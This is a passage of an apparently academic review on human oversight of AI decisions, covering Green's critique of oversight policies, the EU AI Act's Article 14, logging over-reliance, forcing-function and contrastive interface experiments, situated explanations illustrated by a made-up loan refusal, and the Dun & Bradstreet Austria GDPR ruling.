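Many laws respond to these risks by requiring a person to oversee the AI. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all assume people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence does not support.

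Green thinks that human oversight not only fails to help but also does harm, because it makes a faulty system seem acceptable. An agency that could not otherwise defend an unreliable algorithm can say that an official always makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who may have had little time or information to catch the error. For example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider rearrest scores from the program COMPAS in sentencing, partly because judges remained free to disagree with them.

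Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify doing so and show by experiment that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

Green's argument depends only on people often failing to tell right advice from wrong, whether or not they defer to it. An official who follows an algorithm when it confirms a stereotype fails in this way. The interviews with public servants and the lung department at Urbanside both show professionals weighing an AI's output instead of copying it, which could mean that people oversee AI better than Green suggests. But nobody at Urbanside could show that the lung radiologists' corrections were right.

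Replying to another critic of AI in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, Przegalinska argues that human organisations without AI also suppress doubts and repeat their mistakes, so the fair comparison is with how they actually decide. This also applies to Green's argument, since a reviewed algorithm that makes many errors may still be better than the caseworkers it replaced. That is a good reason to measure how well both perform, as Green's procedure would require. It is a weaker defence of the policies Green criticises, because most of them let an agency proceed without measuring either.

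A harder problem for Green's proposal is that institutional oversight could also become routine. An agency under pressure to adopt an algorithm might commission a small, favourable experiment and publish a long document that few people read. Removing the human reviewer in the meantime would also leave some obvious mistakes uncorrected, such as a file belonging to someone else with the same name. The proposal is compatible with keeping the reviewer for such cases, provided nobody treats the reviewer's presence as proof that the system is safe.

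### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

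These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The new dates, as a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, sets out, depend on the type of system:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Article 14 applies from |
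|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Credit assessment, hiring, education, policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

Software that classifies mammograms will usually belong in the second row. The amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, do not change the wording of Article 14. They do allow the European Commission to limit several requirements, including those in Article 14, for AI in certain products if existing safety rules protect people equally well. They also soften a separate duty on staff training, so that organisations must take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

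Article 14 is stronger than a simple requirement for human involvement because it also covers the risk of over-reliance. However, it focuses on awareness of that risk, which is only loosely connected to performance. A warning can help, as it did in the hiring experiment that Romeo and Conti reviewed. But reviewers could receive clear warnings and an override button from a provider and still accept nearly every wrong answer. The Article sets no maximum rate of over-reliance and does not expressly require anyone to measure that rate.

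Technical standards may eventually fill that gap. Delays in writing them were one reason for postponing the rules, and by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Until the others exist, it is uncertain what evidence of effective oversight a regulator will accept. A bank that prepares for December 2027 with a training course and a tick-box for "human review" would be doing roughly what Green warns about.

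### Why wrong acceptances stay hidden

Over-reliance at work is hard to measure because accepted errors leave few traces. Suppose the made-up bank's model recommends refusing 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those 300 would have repaid. If officers overrule 30 of the refusals and 15 of those borrowers repay, the bank learns of 15 mistakes by the model. If officers overrule none, the bank learns of no mistakes, although the model has still made 60. The bank therefore has less evidence against deferring to the model when its officers defer more often. The MIT Solve organisers had the same problem with rejected ventures.

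Hospital records can also hide an AI's part in a medical error. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system that detects 95 per cent of lung nodules. When it misses one, the lack of an alert may reassure the radiologist, who looks less carefully and misses the nodule too. The hospital then records only a human oversight. Karraz and Shahin call this reassurance "AI omission trust". They offer it as a hypothesis, without new data, but it fits the experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which readers caught fewer of the cancers that a commercial product had missed.

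They also argue that making clinicians commit to their own judgement first cannot prevent these errors, because no alert triggers the extra step. That is true only if the step depends on an alert. At Urbanside, radiologists were supposed to form an opinion on every case before opening the AI's result, including cases where the AI had found nothing.

### What to log

An organisation that wants to know whether its staff over-rely on an AI needs to record, for each case, the person's first judgement, the AI's output, the final decision and the later outcome. These rows for mammograms show why all four matter.

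| First judgement | AI output | Final decision | Later outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | No cancer | No cancer | Cancer | The reader gave up a right answer |
| No cancer | No cancer | No cancer | Cancer | The reader and the AI both missed it |
| Cancer | No cancer | Cancer | Cancer | The reader rejected wrong advice |
| No cancer | Cancer | Cancer | Cancer | The AI corrected the reader |

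Without the first column, the first two rows would look identical, although they call for different remedies. If a hospital has many cases like the first, its readers are abandoning good judgements. If it has many like the second, it may need a better AI or better training in the cancers that both miss. Without the outcome, the hospital can count only how often staff overrule the AI. A fall in that rate from 20 to 5 per cent could mean that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking.

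Staff have to save their first judgement before the AI's answer appears, or they will tend to enter whatever agrees with it. This adds little work where staff already decide first, as at Urbanside, but it would add more where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. In that case, an organisation could ask for a first judgement in a random sample of cases. The AI may affect even a saved first judgement, since readers who know that help is coming may search less carefully. Comparing these judgements with those made on days when the AI was unavailable would give some idea of the size of this effect.

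Outcome data is the most expensive part to collect. A hospital can ask a second reader to re-examine a random sample of cases in which the first reader and the AI agreed, and check cancer registries years later. A bank can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and accept that some will default. The AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be far too short to reveal most cancers missed in breast screening. The logs record what the system did, but generally need not include what the person thought before seeing its answer.

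Organisations would also benefit from recording which version of the model was running and whether the person opened the explanation. If the software also hid the explanation in a random share of cases, the organisation could find out whether explanations reduce over-reliance among its own staff and in its own conditions, which existing research can rarely show.

The log will be useful only if people fill it in honestly. Procter and colleagues recount a study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s, where the sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner found that most patient files lacked information they needed for their research. The files were adequate for the staff's purpose, which was to show that the clinic had dealt properly with its patients. Radiologists who expect a manager to use their first judgements against them will likewise write what is easiest to defend, such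 as "indeterminate", and the hospital will learn very little from the first column.

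## Interfaces that make people check the AI's answer

A hospital may learn from its logs that its radiologists often abandon correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. It can then train or warn them, or change what appears on the screen. Designers have tried delaying the AI's answer so that people think first, adding arguments against it, leaving it out, and making evidence easy to access.

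### Thinking before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think. Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something low in carbohydrates that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in the photograph and suggested replacing something else.

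Three designs tried to make people think before they accepted a suggestion:

- *Answer first:* people chose without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their choice.
- *Wait:* people saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- *Ask:* people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs, which showed the suggestion and its explanation at once, and with no AI. Each of the 199 online workers used two designs. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

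| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled error recovery, but people without any AI did much better on the same questions. Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that people with forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67 per cent against 72 without forcing. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show which one a designer should choose.

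Buçinca and colleagues say that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings show a milder dislike. On a five-point scale, people rated the complexity of the forcing designs at 2.95 and of the ordinary ones at 2.64, a significant difference. They were slightly less willing to use the forcing designs and trusted them slightly less, but neither difference was significant. Higher trust and a stronger wish to use the system correlated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A company that picks its design by user ratings could therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through.

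Some dislike of these interfaces is to be expected. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

The researchers also checked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got both ingredients right 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without it. Among people low in the trait, the difference between 6 per cent with forcing and 3 per cent without it was not significant. But this evidence that forcing helps some people less comes from a measure on which almost everyone failed. On the easier part of the task, choosing what to remove, both groups gained about equally, with error recovery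 rising from 8 to 29 per cent in one group and from 9 to 26 per cent in the other.

### Later tests of forcing

People who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer can still abandon a correct answer when the AI is wrong. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then received one of six further aids. In 203 cases, the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 94 of these (46 per cent) the participant switched to a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found that the order of advice made no significant difference to accuracy in judging skin photographs, which also suggests that answering first is weak protection.

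Two of the aids Chen and colleagues tested were meant to make people reflect. One asked them questions about the AI's suggestion, and the other asked for their own input. Neither significantly improved accuracy. The researchers suspect the questions demanded too much effort, but with only 18 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Participants saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. In both tasks, people could finish the check themselves, for instance by adding up the lengths along a path, but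 a radiologist could not do the same with half a heat map.

The problem of rejecting too much also occurs with advice from language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarises an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which several interventions reduced over-reliance but did not make reliance more appropriate. A delay or a warning can make people doubt an AI's answer, but it gives them no new information about whether the answer is right.

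### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues tested a design that adds information by having a language model write reasons why the AI's answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong. They included both because a written rationale normally supports the AI's answer, and a reader who can't think of an objection may assume there is none.

The study used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out a long reasoning trace before answering, had solved half of them correctly. The participants had finished high school and knew the basics, but could rarely solve such problems themselves. Each participant judged whether the AI's answers to eight problems were right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

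| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that only the paired arguments really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Full reasoning traces did as well as the paired arguments on the simple measure of this ability in the last column. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

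People who saw the paired arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but people who saw reasoning traces accepted more of the right ones. The better choice depends on whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. A student checking homework might prefer the trace, while an engineer checking the load on a bridge would probably want the paired arguments.

Even the fall from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent could easily be due to chance, because each percentage comes from about 100 judgements. The paper reports no significance tests for these results.

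A language model can also generate arguments against a correct answer. In the paper's printed example, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but did not show that the AI had made any of them. A reader who can't do the integral has no way to know whether the doubt is justified.

Such doubts may be especially harmful to people who need no help. When participants said they already knew how to solve the problem, their judgements were right 80.0 per cent of the time with the bare answer and 61.5 per cent with paired arguments. When they thought they might solve it given more time, their judgements were right 47.4 per cent of the time with the bare answer and 64.0 per cent with paired arguments. These subgroups were even smaller, so the percentages are only weak evidence.

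Paired arguments take longer to read, since each side could run to 250 words. Participants found them helpful in 72.4 per cent of cases, compared with 83.0 per cent for the one-sided argument, although the one-sided argument led them to accept the most wrong answers.

### Leaving out the recommendation

Even with arguments on both sides, the reader knows which answer the AI chose. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed "evaluative AI", which doesn't choose an answer. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that helps people think of hypotheses and weigh them, but leaves the decision to the user. A radiologist who suspects cancer could ask what in the image counts for and against it, and then ask the same about a harmless cyst. The radiologist would have no recommendation to copy, but the system could still mislead by selecting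 the wrong evidence.

Reicherts and colleagues recount two earlier tests of similar designs. Ma and colleagues had people classify texts, showing some the features for and against each possible answer and others the features that counted against their own choice. Each design had advantages and disadvantages compared with a direct recommendation. Zhang and colleagues gave airline pilots a recommended airport, continuous support, or both. The continuous support put the relevant information in one place and highlighted constraints at nearby airports. Pilots accepted it more readily than the recommendation and over-relied on it less, and they decided faster when they had both.

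Reicherts and colleagues asked 21 people to adjust an investment portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. One assistant recommended funds, while the other asked participants to write down what they planned to do and why, then commented in their text. With the second assistant, participants reached slightly better portfolios and found it easier to fit the AI's advice into their own thinking, but they had to work harder. The recommendations gave them more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which assistant they preferred. With so few people and no single correct portfolio, the difference in outcomes is only suggestive.

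Two small trials tested ways to support doctors without telling them the AI's diagnosis. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 16 orthopaedists to look for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays. After giving a first diagnosis, each doctor saw three similar past cases with known diagnoses. Two matched the doctor's diagnosis, and one had the opposite diagnosis.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant. They changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and five for the worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. They left 50 of their 61 original mistakes uncorrected, possibly because two of the three past cases always supported their first opinion. The trainees rated the past cases as more useful than the specialists did, yet six of the ten specialists became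 more accurate and no trainee did.

The second trial, *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), tested contrasting explanations. The design is called "Judicial AI" because the doctor hears both sides and gives the verdict. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays alone, then saw one heat map for each of the two opposing diagnoses. Experienced doctors became more accurate on complex cases, though the improvement was only just statistically significant (p = .045). Less experienced doctors benefited less, perhaps because comparing two maps was too demanding.

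Both trials compared the doctors' final answers with their own first ones, so some of the improvement may come from looking again. Neither comparison shows what the same doctors would have done with an ordinary AI recommendation. The trials therefore can't establish that leaving out the recommendation reduces over-reliance. Leaving it out may also lose some of the benefit of an accurate AI.

The medical literature offers little other evidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Most of the studies that measured whether clinicians understood or trusted the explanations reported good results. Only six explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases the AI had got wrong, and only two of those had favourable results. One used similar past cases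 and the other used contrasting explanations. The review also describes the rise from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent as significant, which the trial's own analysis contradicts.

Some professionals may object to being shown alternatives at all. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), eight American judges who had experience with the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, thought aloud as they decided whether to release defendants before trial. After each decision, the researchers showed them how the score would have changed if some facts about the defendant had been different. A designer might see these counterfactuals as a way to test the tool, but the judges thought it improper to consider hypothetical facts about a defendant, even though the hypotheticals concerned only the score.

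### Evidence and uncertainty

A person who doubts an answer needs something to check it against, and in fact-checking the obvious candidate is the source. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes a user study, conducted with Greta Warren and colleagues, of how evidence and explanations each help people check an AI's verdict on a claim.

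Counting how often people accept an AI's verdicts doesn't show whether they checked them. Suppose an AI rates a health claim as false and adds a persuasive explanation. One reader accepts the verdict because of the explanation. Another opens the medical trial behind the verdict, sees that the treatment failed, and accepts it for that reason. If the AI had been wrong and its explanation equally persuasive, only the second reader would have had a good chance of noticing. An explanation could even increase over-reliance by making the source seem unnecessary to read.

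Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link, so an interface could make checking easier by showing the relevant passage next to the AI's answer. But the software would have to choose the passage, and a poor choice could leave out the sentence that contradicts the AI.

Reicherts and colleagues mention a medical version of this idea, a tool by Yang and colleagues in which a language model searches the biomedical literature for evidence for or against an AI's suggestion. Reicherts and colleagues also report that radiologists in a study by Yildirim and colleagues preferred AI that gathered evidence or did tedious parts of the work over AI that interpreted the evidence for them.

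Showing uncertainty requires much less reading. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence became significantly more accurate, although only 18 people saw it. One of the ordinary designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure, but it did not do significantly better than the explanation alone.

A confidence figure can make people's trust more appropriate without improving their decisions. This happened in an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, cited by Palod and colleagues, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones when both had similar confidence. Suppose an AI is 90 per cent confident in each of 100 diagnoses, and exactly 90 of them are right. The figure is accurate, and a doctor who sees it knows to expect about ten errors, but it is the same for every diagnosis. It helps the doctor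 decide which groups of cases to examine more carefully, but not which ten diagnoses to reject. It is even less useful if the AI is overconfident.

Another chapter of Sun's thesis develops explanations of where a fact-checking model's uncertainty comes from. These could be more useful to the reader than a percentage. If the uncertainty comes from two sources that disagree, for example, a reader who knows that can compare them.

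### Trust based on testing

Some critics think designers are trying to solve the wrong problem. In 2021, the philosopher Juan Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma argued that doctors can be justified in trusting a medical AI they don't understand if it comes from a reliable process. Signs of reliability include thorough testing, stable results when conditions change, and a good record in use. Medicine already accepts some treatments on similar grounds, because trials show they work even though nobody fully understands how. Durán and Jongsma did not conclude that doctors should always act on the AI's output, since a reliable prediction doesn't settle what is best for a patient.

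Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the argument in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with dozens of contributors. These include Stefan Haufe and Marzyeh Ghassemi, whose research on suppressor variables and on skin diagnosis gave reasons to doubt common explanations. The paper proposes that expert communities should certify AI systems by checking predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Users could then rely on a system because it performs consistently, whether or not they understand its internal workings. The paper accepts that explanation tools can help developers find faults, but objects to using post-hoc explanations as a basis for users' trust.

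This is close to what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust. Nobody has to check whether an explanation is faithful, and a fluent explanation can't improve a test result. But experts have to collect cases with known outcomes and repeat the work when the model or the patients change.

The main objection is that a system's average reliability can differ from its reliability on the kind of case the user is judging. Suppose a network classified 900 of 1,000 mammograms correctly in a hospital's test. It got 768 of the 800 cases with large masses right (96 per cent), but only 132 of the 200 with faint calcifications (66 per cent). A radiologist who knows only the overall figure of 90 per cent will trust the network too much with calcifications and slightly too little with masses.

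Certifiers can partly answer this objection by reporting results for each kind of case, but the groups soon become too small to give a precise figure. If the hospital had tested only 20 patients with calcifications, dense breasts and a previous operation, and the network had been right about 18 of them, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. Even a precise figure would leave the radiologist in the same position as the doctor with 100 diagnoses at 90 per cent confidence.

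Users need information about individual cases, which a post-hoc explanation does not necessarily provide. Last year's mammogram or a biopsy result is evidence about the diagnosis itself, so it can reveal an error even when the system is usually right. A hospital could therefore test the AI to decide where radiologists should rely on it at all, and design the screen so that they can easily open earlier scans and biopsy results.

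In *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, Gerdes (2024) calls for both thorough validation in real clinics and practical but incomplete explanations that help a doctor and patient reach a decision together. A patient deciding whether to have a biopsy may reasonably ask how often the AI is wrong about women like her and what the doctor can see in the image.

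## What explanations fitted to a user's situation would require

A patient may want to know the AI's error rate, a radiologist whether to follow it on a particular mammogram, and a hospital inspector whether it misses more cancers in some groups of patients than in others. A heat map would answer none of these questions. A situated explanation is fitted to the user's role, question, task and organisation, and includes who used the system before and with what result. There is little evidence so far that such explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes.

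### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. (This is the Tim Miller who proposed evaluative AI.) The survey has four main findings:

- People ask why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the other thing the foil.
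- They expect one or two causes, not a complete list.
- A statistical generalisation does not satisfy them unless a cause comes with it.
- An explanation is part of a conversation, and the explainer fits it to what the listener seems to believe already.

The first finding matters for loans. An applicant who asks "why did you refuse me?" may want to know why the bank didn't approve her, why it approved a colleague on the same salary, or why it lent to her last year but not this year. The answers might be her debts, her short time in the job and a change in the bank's rules, respectively. SHAP scores use a fourth foil. They explain why her result differs from the average customer's, which she probably didn't ask about.

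Miller's survey describes what people expect from an explanation, which may not be what protects them from error. Miller notes that cognitive biases influence which causes people select, so a developer who closely copied everyday explanations might only make the AI's explanations more plausible. People may find an error rate unsatisfying as a reason for refusing a loan, but a loan officer needs it to decide how far to rely on the model. Feature scores can't supply the causes people want, because the scores describe the model and not the world.

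Some researchers go further and treat an explanation as something two parties build together. On this view, nobody can fix the subject of the explanation in advance. Suppose an AI system advises a job seeker to take an unusual combination of courses. She may first want a justification and then, once she knows more about the work, help deciding what to do next. The explainer watches for signs of understanding and gives more or less help, as a good teacher would. Clark and Krych found that pairs of people who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors on a joint task as pairs who could. But that task was not an explanation, and neither partner was a machine. How software would work out what a listener has understood remains an open question.

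*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also recommends explaining models interactively, over several rounds if necessary. But He and Aishwarya's experiment with a chat assistant showed that conversation alone is a poor safeguard.

### Who is asking

Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, argue that designers should begin by asking "explainable to whom?" The engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger need different explanations. Both also have social relationships, so a designer who studies one person at one screen will only partly understand that person.

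Their case study shows how this approach can go wrong. They recorded 60 people thinking aloud while playing *Frogger*, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They then trained a neural network on the more than 2,000 comments they collected, to produce similar comments for an AI player. One version of the network was given only the small area around the frog that the AI itself used. The other was given the whole screen, including things the AI did not use, and was meant to give fuller reasons.

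Viewers preferred detailed reasons, which helped them form a stable picture of how the AI behaved. A designer who followed that preference would tend to choose the version that could mention things the AI never considered. Ehsan and Riedl accept some loss of accuracy for speed, and regard the game as a safe first step. They measured how people perceived the comments but did not test whether people could use them to spot a bad move.

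People affected by a decision have further questions. *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* (Kou and Gui, 2020) studied players of the online game *League of Legends*, where an AI system punishes abusive behaviour with anything from a chat ban to permanent suspension. Penalised players went to an official forum to find out where the community drew the line between acceptable and toxic behaviour, how the system had reached its decision, and what they could do next.

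Feature attributions address only the question about the system. The forum users chose to ask for help, so they may not represent everyone the system punished. Other players couldn't look inside the system either, and some of their answers may have been wrong.

### What colleagues did with the advice

An office worker who doubts an AI's advice will often ask a colleague. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Expanding Explainability*, tried to put what a colleague would know on the screen, and call the result social transparency. Four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies helped them decide to show who did what with the AI's advice, when, and why.

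The researchers then interviewed 29 people who used or developed AI systems, eight of them salespeople. Each participant played a seller quoting a client a price for software. A mock AI tool recommended $100 and listed the features behind the recommendation. After naming a price, participants saw how three colleagues had handled similar recommendations, whether each sale had succeeded, and a comment from each colleague. One colleague, a director, had sold below cost to keep a customer.

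| | With the AI's advice and feature list | After the colleagues' records |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Mean confidence (out of 10) | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Twenty-six of the 29 participants lowered their price. They may have learned something useful about the client or copied a director, and prices would have moved closer together either way. The client was not real, so there was no correct price, and no comparison group reconsidered its price without seeing the colleagues' records. Ehsan and colleagues did not design the study to measure an effect, and they call its insights formative rather than evaluative.

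The participants' interview comments are more informative. Some trusted the AI less after reading about its failures and felt surer of their own judgement. Others described "transitive trust", meaning they would trust the AI because colleagues they trusted had accepted its advice. One security analyst said that knowing a colleague had done something similar "distributes the risk". That feeling of shared risk might give someone the courage to overrule the AI, but it would be just as reassuring to someone who accepts its advice.

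Participants ranked what happened (mean rank 1.90) and why (1.97) as the most important information. They ranked who was involved (3.03) and when it happened (3.10) as much less important. This makes it easier to protect privacy, because names are the most sensitive part of the record.

*Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out that an organisation can add such a record without changing the AI model, even if the model is a black box. A hospital or bank could therefore start with the software it already has. But the record would not make the model's own explanations more faithful.

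### Requirements that can fail a test

These proposals and the earlier evidence on checking and reliance suggest that a situated explanation should provide seven things. An organisation needs a way to find out when an explanation fails to provide them.

| The explanation should fit or include | A possible test |
|---|---|
| The user's role and question | Ask users what they have to decide, then see whether they can answer that question correctly |
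| The contrast they care about | Ask what would have led to the other outcome, and run the model to see whether they are right |
| What they can check or change | Put an error in the data and count how many users find it |
| The system's record on similar cases | Compare users' estimates of the error rate with the real rate |
| What colleagues did and how it turned out | Include cases in which colleagues were wrong, and count how many users copy them |
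| Who is answerable | Ask users to name the person who can correct the data, the decision or the model |
| A way to question or appeal | Compare how often people challenge right and wrong decisions |

The tests measure what people can do with an explanation. A satisfaction survey would be cheaper, but in several experiments people liked explanations that did not help them. The requirements can also conflict. For example, a detailed record of colleagues' decisions may help a loan officer but expose other customers' finances, so an organisation has to decide what each kind of reader should see.

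### One refusal, three explanations

In a made-up case, Anna asks a bank for €12,000. The bank's model gives the average customer a score of 62 and recommends a loan at 60 or above. Anna gets 54. The officer sees these SHAP scores:

| Feature | Anna's value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 5 months | −9 |
| Monthly debt repayments | €450 | −4 |
| Monthly income | €2,600 | −3 |
| Size of loan | €12,000 | +1 |
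| Missed payments in five years | None | +7 |

The scores add up to −8, which correctly accounts for the gap between 62 and 54. If Anna had been in the job for 12 months, the model would have given her 58 and still recommended refusal, yet most readers would conclude from the scores that the new job was the main obstacle.

The debt figure is the one to check, because it includes €250 a month for a car loan that Anna has already paid off. With the correct figure of €200, the model gives her 61 and recommends approval. The score of −4 does not show this, because it compares her repayments with the average customer's, about €307. The correction takes her from well above that average to well below it and raises her result by seven points.

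The same refusal could come with a different explanation for each reader:

| | Loan officer | Anna | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should I follow this recommendation? | What would have got me the loan? | Does the bank refuse some people wrongly? |
| Contrast | Refuse or approve | This refusal or an approval | Anna or a similar applicant from another group |
| To check or change | The car loan entry is three months old. Without it, the score is 61. | We counted €250 a month for a car loan. If you have repaid it, send us proof. | Rerun the model on the logged data. Compare a sample of debt entries with lenders' own records. |
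| Record on similar cases | The bank approved 50 random applicants with scores from 50 to 59, and 41 repaid. | Last year 100 people disputed their data, and the bank changed 30 decisions. | Repayment among the random approvals, by sex, age and region |
| Colleagues' decisions | Officers found old debts in 12 similar files and approved the loans. Eleven borrowers repaid. | Nothing, to protect other customers | Overrides and their results at each branch |
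| Who is answerable | You for this decision, the head of credit risk for the model | A named officer at the branch | The head of credit risk |
| Next step | Ask Anna about the car loan | Ask for a correction, or for a review by another officer | Require the bank to update old debt entries |

The officer's figures come from only 50 random approvals, so the true share who repay could plausibly be anywhere from about 69 to 90 per cent. Even if 82 per cent is right, approving everyone in this range may be a bad idea. If each repaid loan earns the bank €1,000 and each default costs it €6,000, the 41 good loans earn €41,000 and the nine bad ones lose €54,000. The record therefore supports refusing people with Anna's original score, and the reason to approve her is the mistake in her file.

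The result for colleagues, 11 out of 12, looks better than the general record, but officers chose those applicants after finding an error. The result therefore offers some support for correcting an old debt but almost none for overruling the model on a hunch.

The software can't detect that Anna has repaid the car loan. It can show only that the loan entry is old and that the recommendation depends on it. Anna would notice the mistake at once, so the bank should show her the data before it makes a final decision, when she can correct them with a phone call instead of an appeal.

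With her version of the explanation, Anna still depends on the bank to choose which changes to mention. Only the auditor can compare results across many applicants to see whether the model treats some groups unfairly.

### What European law gives the applicant

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the people who oversee a system, but Anna also needs rights of her own. The leading European case on such rights is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, CK's credit score was in fact good.

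The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient, but the agency supplied nothing more and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment. A second court then appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's list included:

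- the personal data the agency had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value
- the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check her own

The second court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required, and the Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first judgment. According to its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

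"Actually applied" is close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. A plausible story about a typical applicant would not meet it, and neither would "equal weighting" if that was not what the agency did. The suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual, like the sentence about Anna's car loan, but the Court offers it as one suitable method and does not require it.

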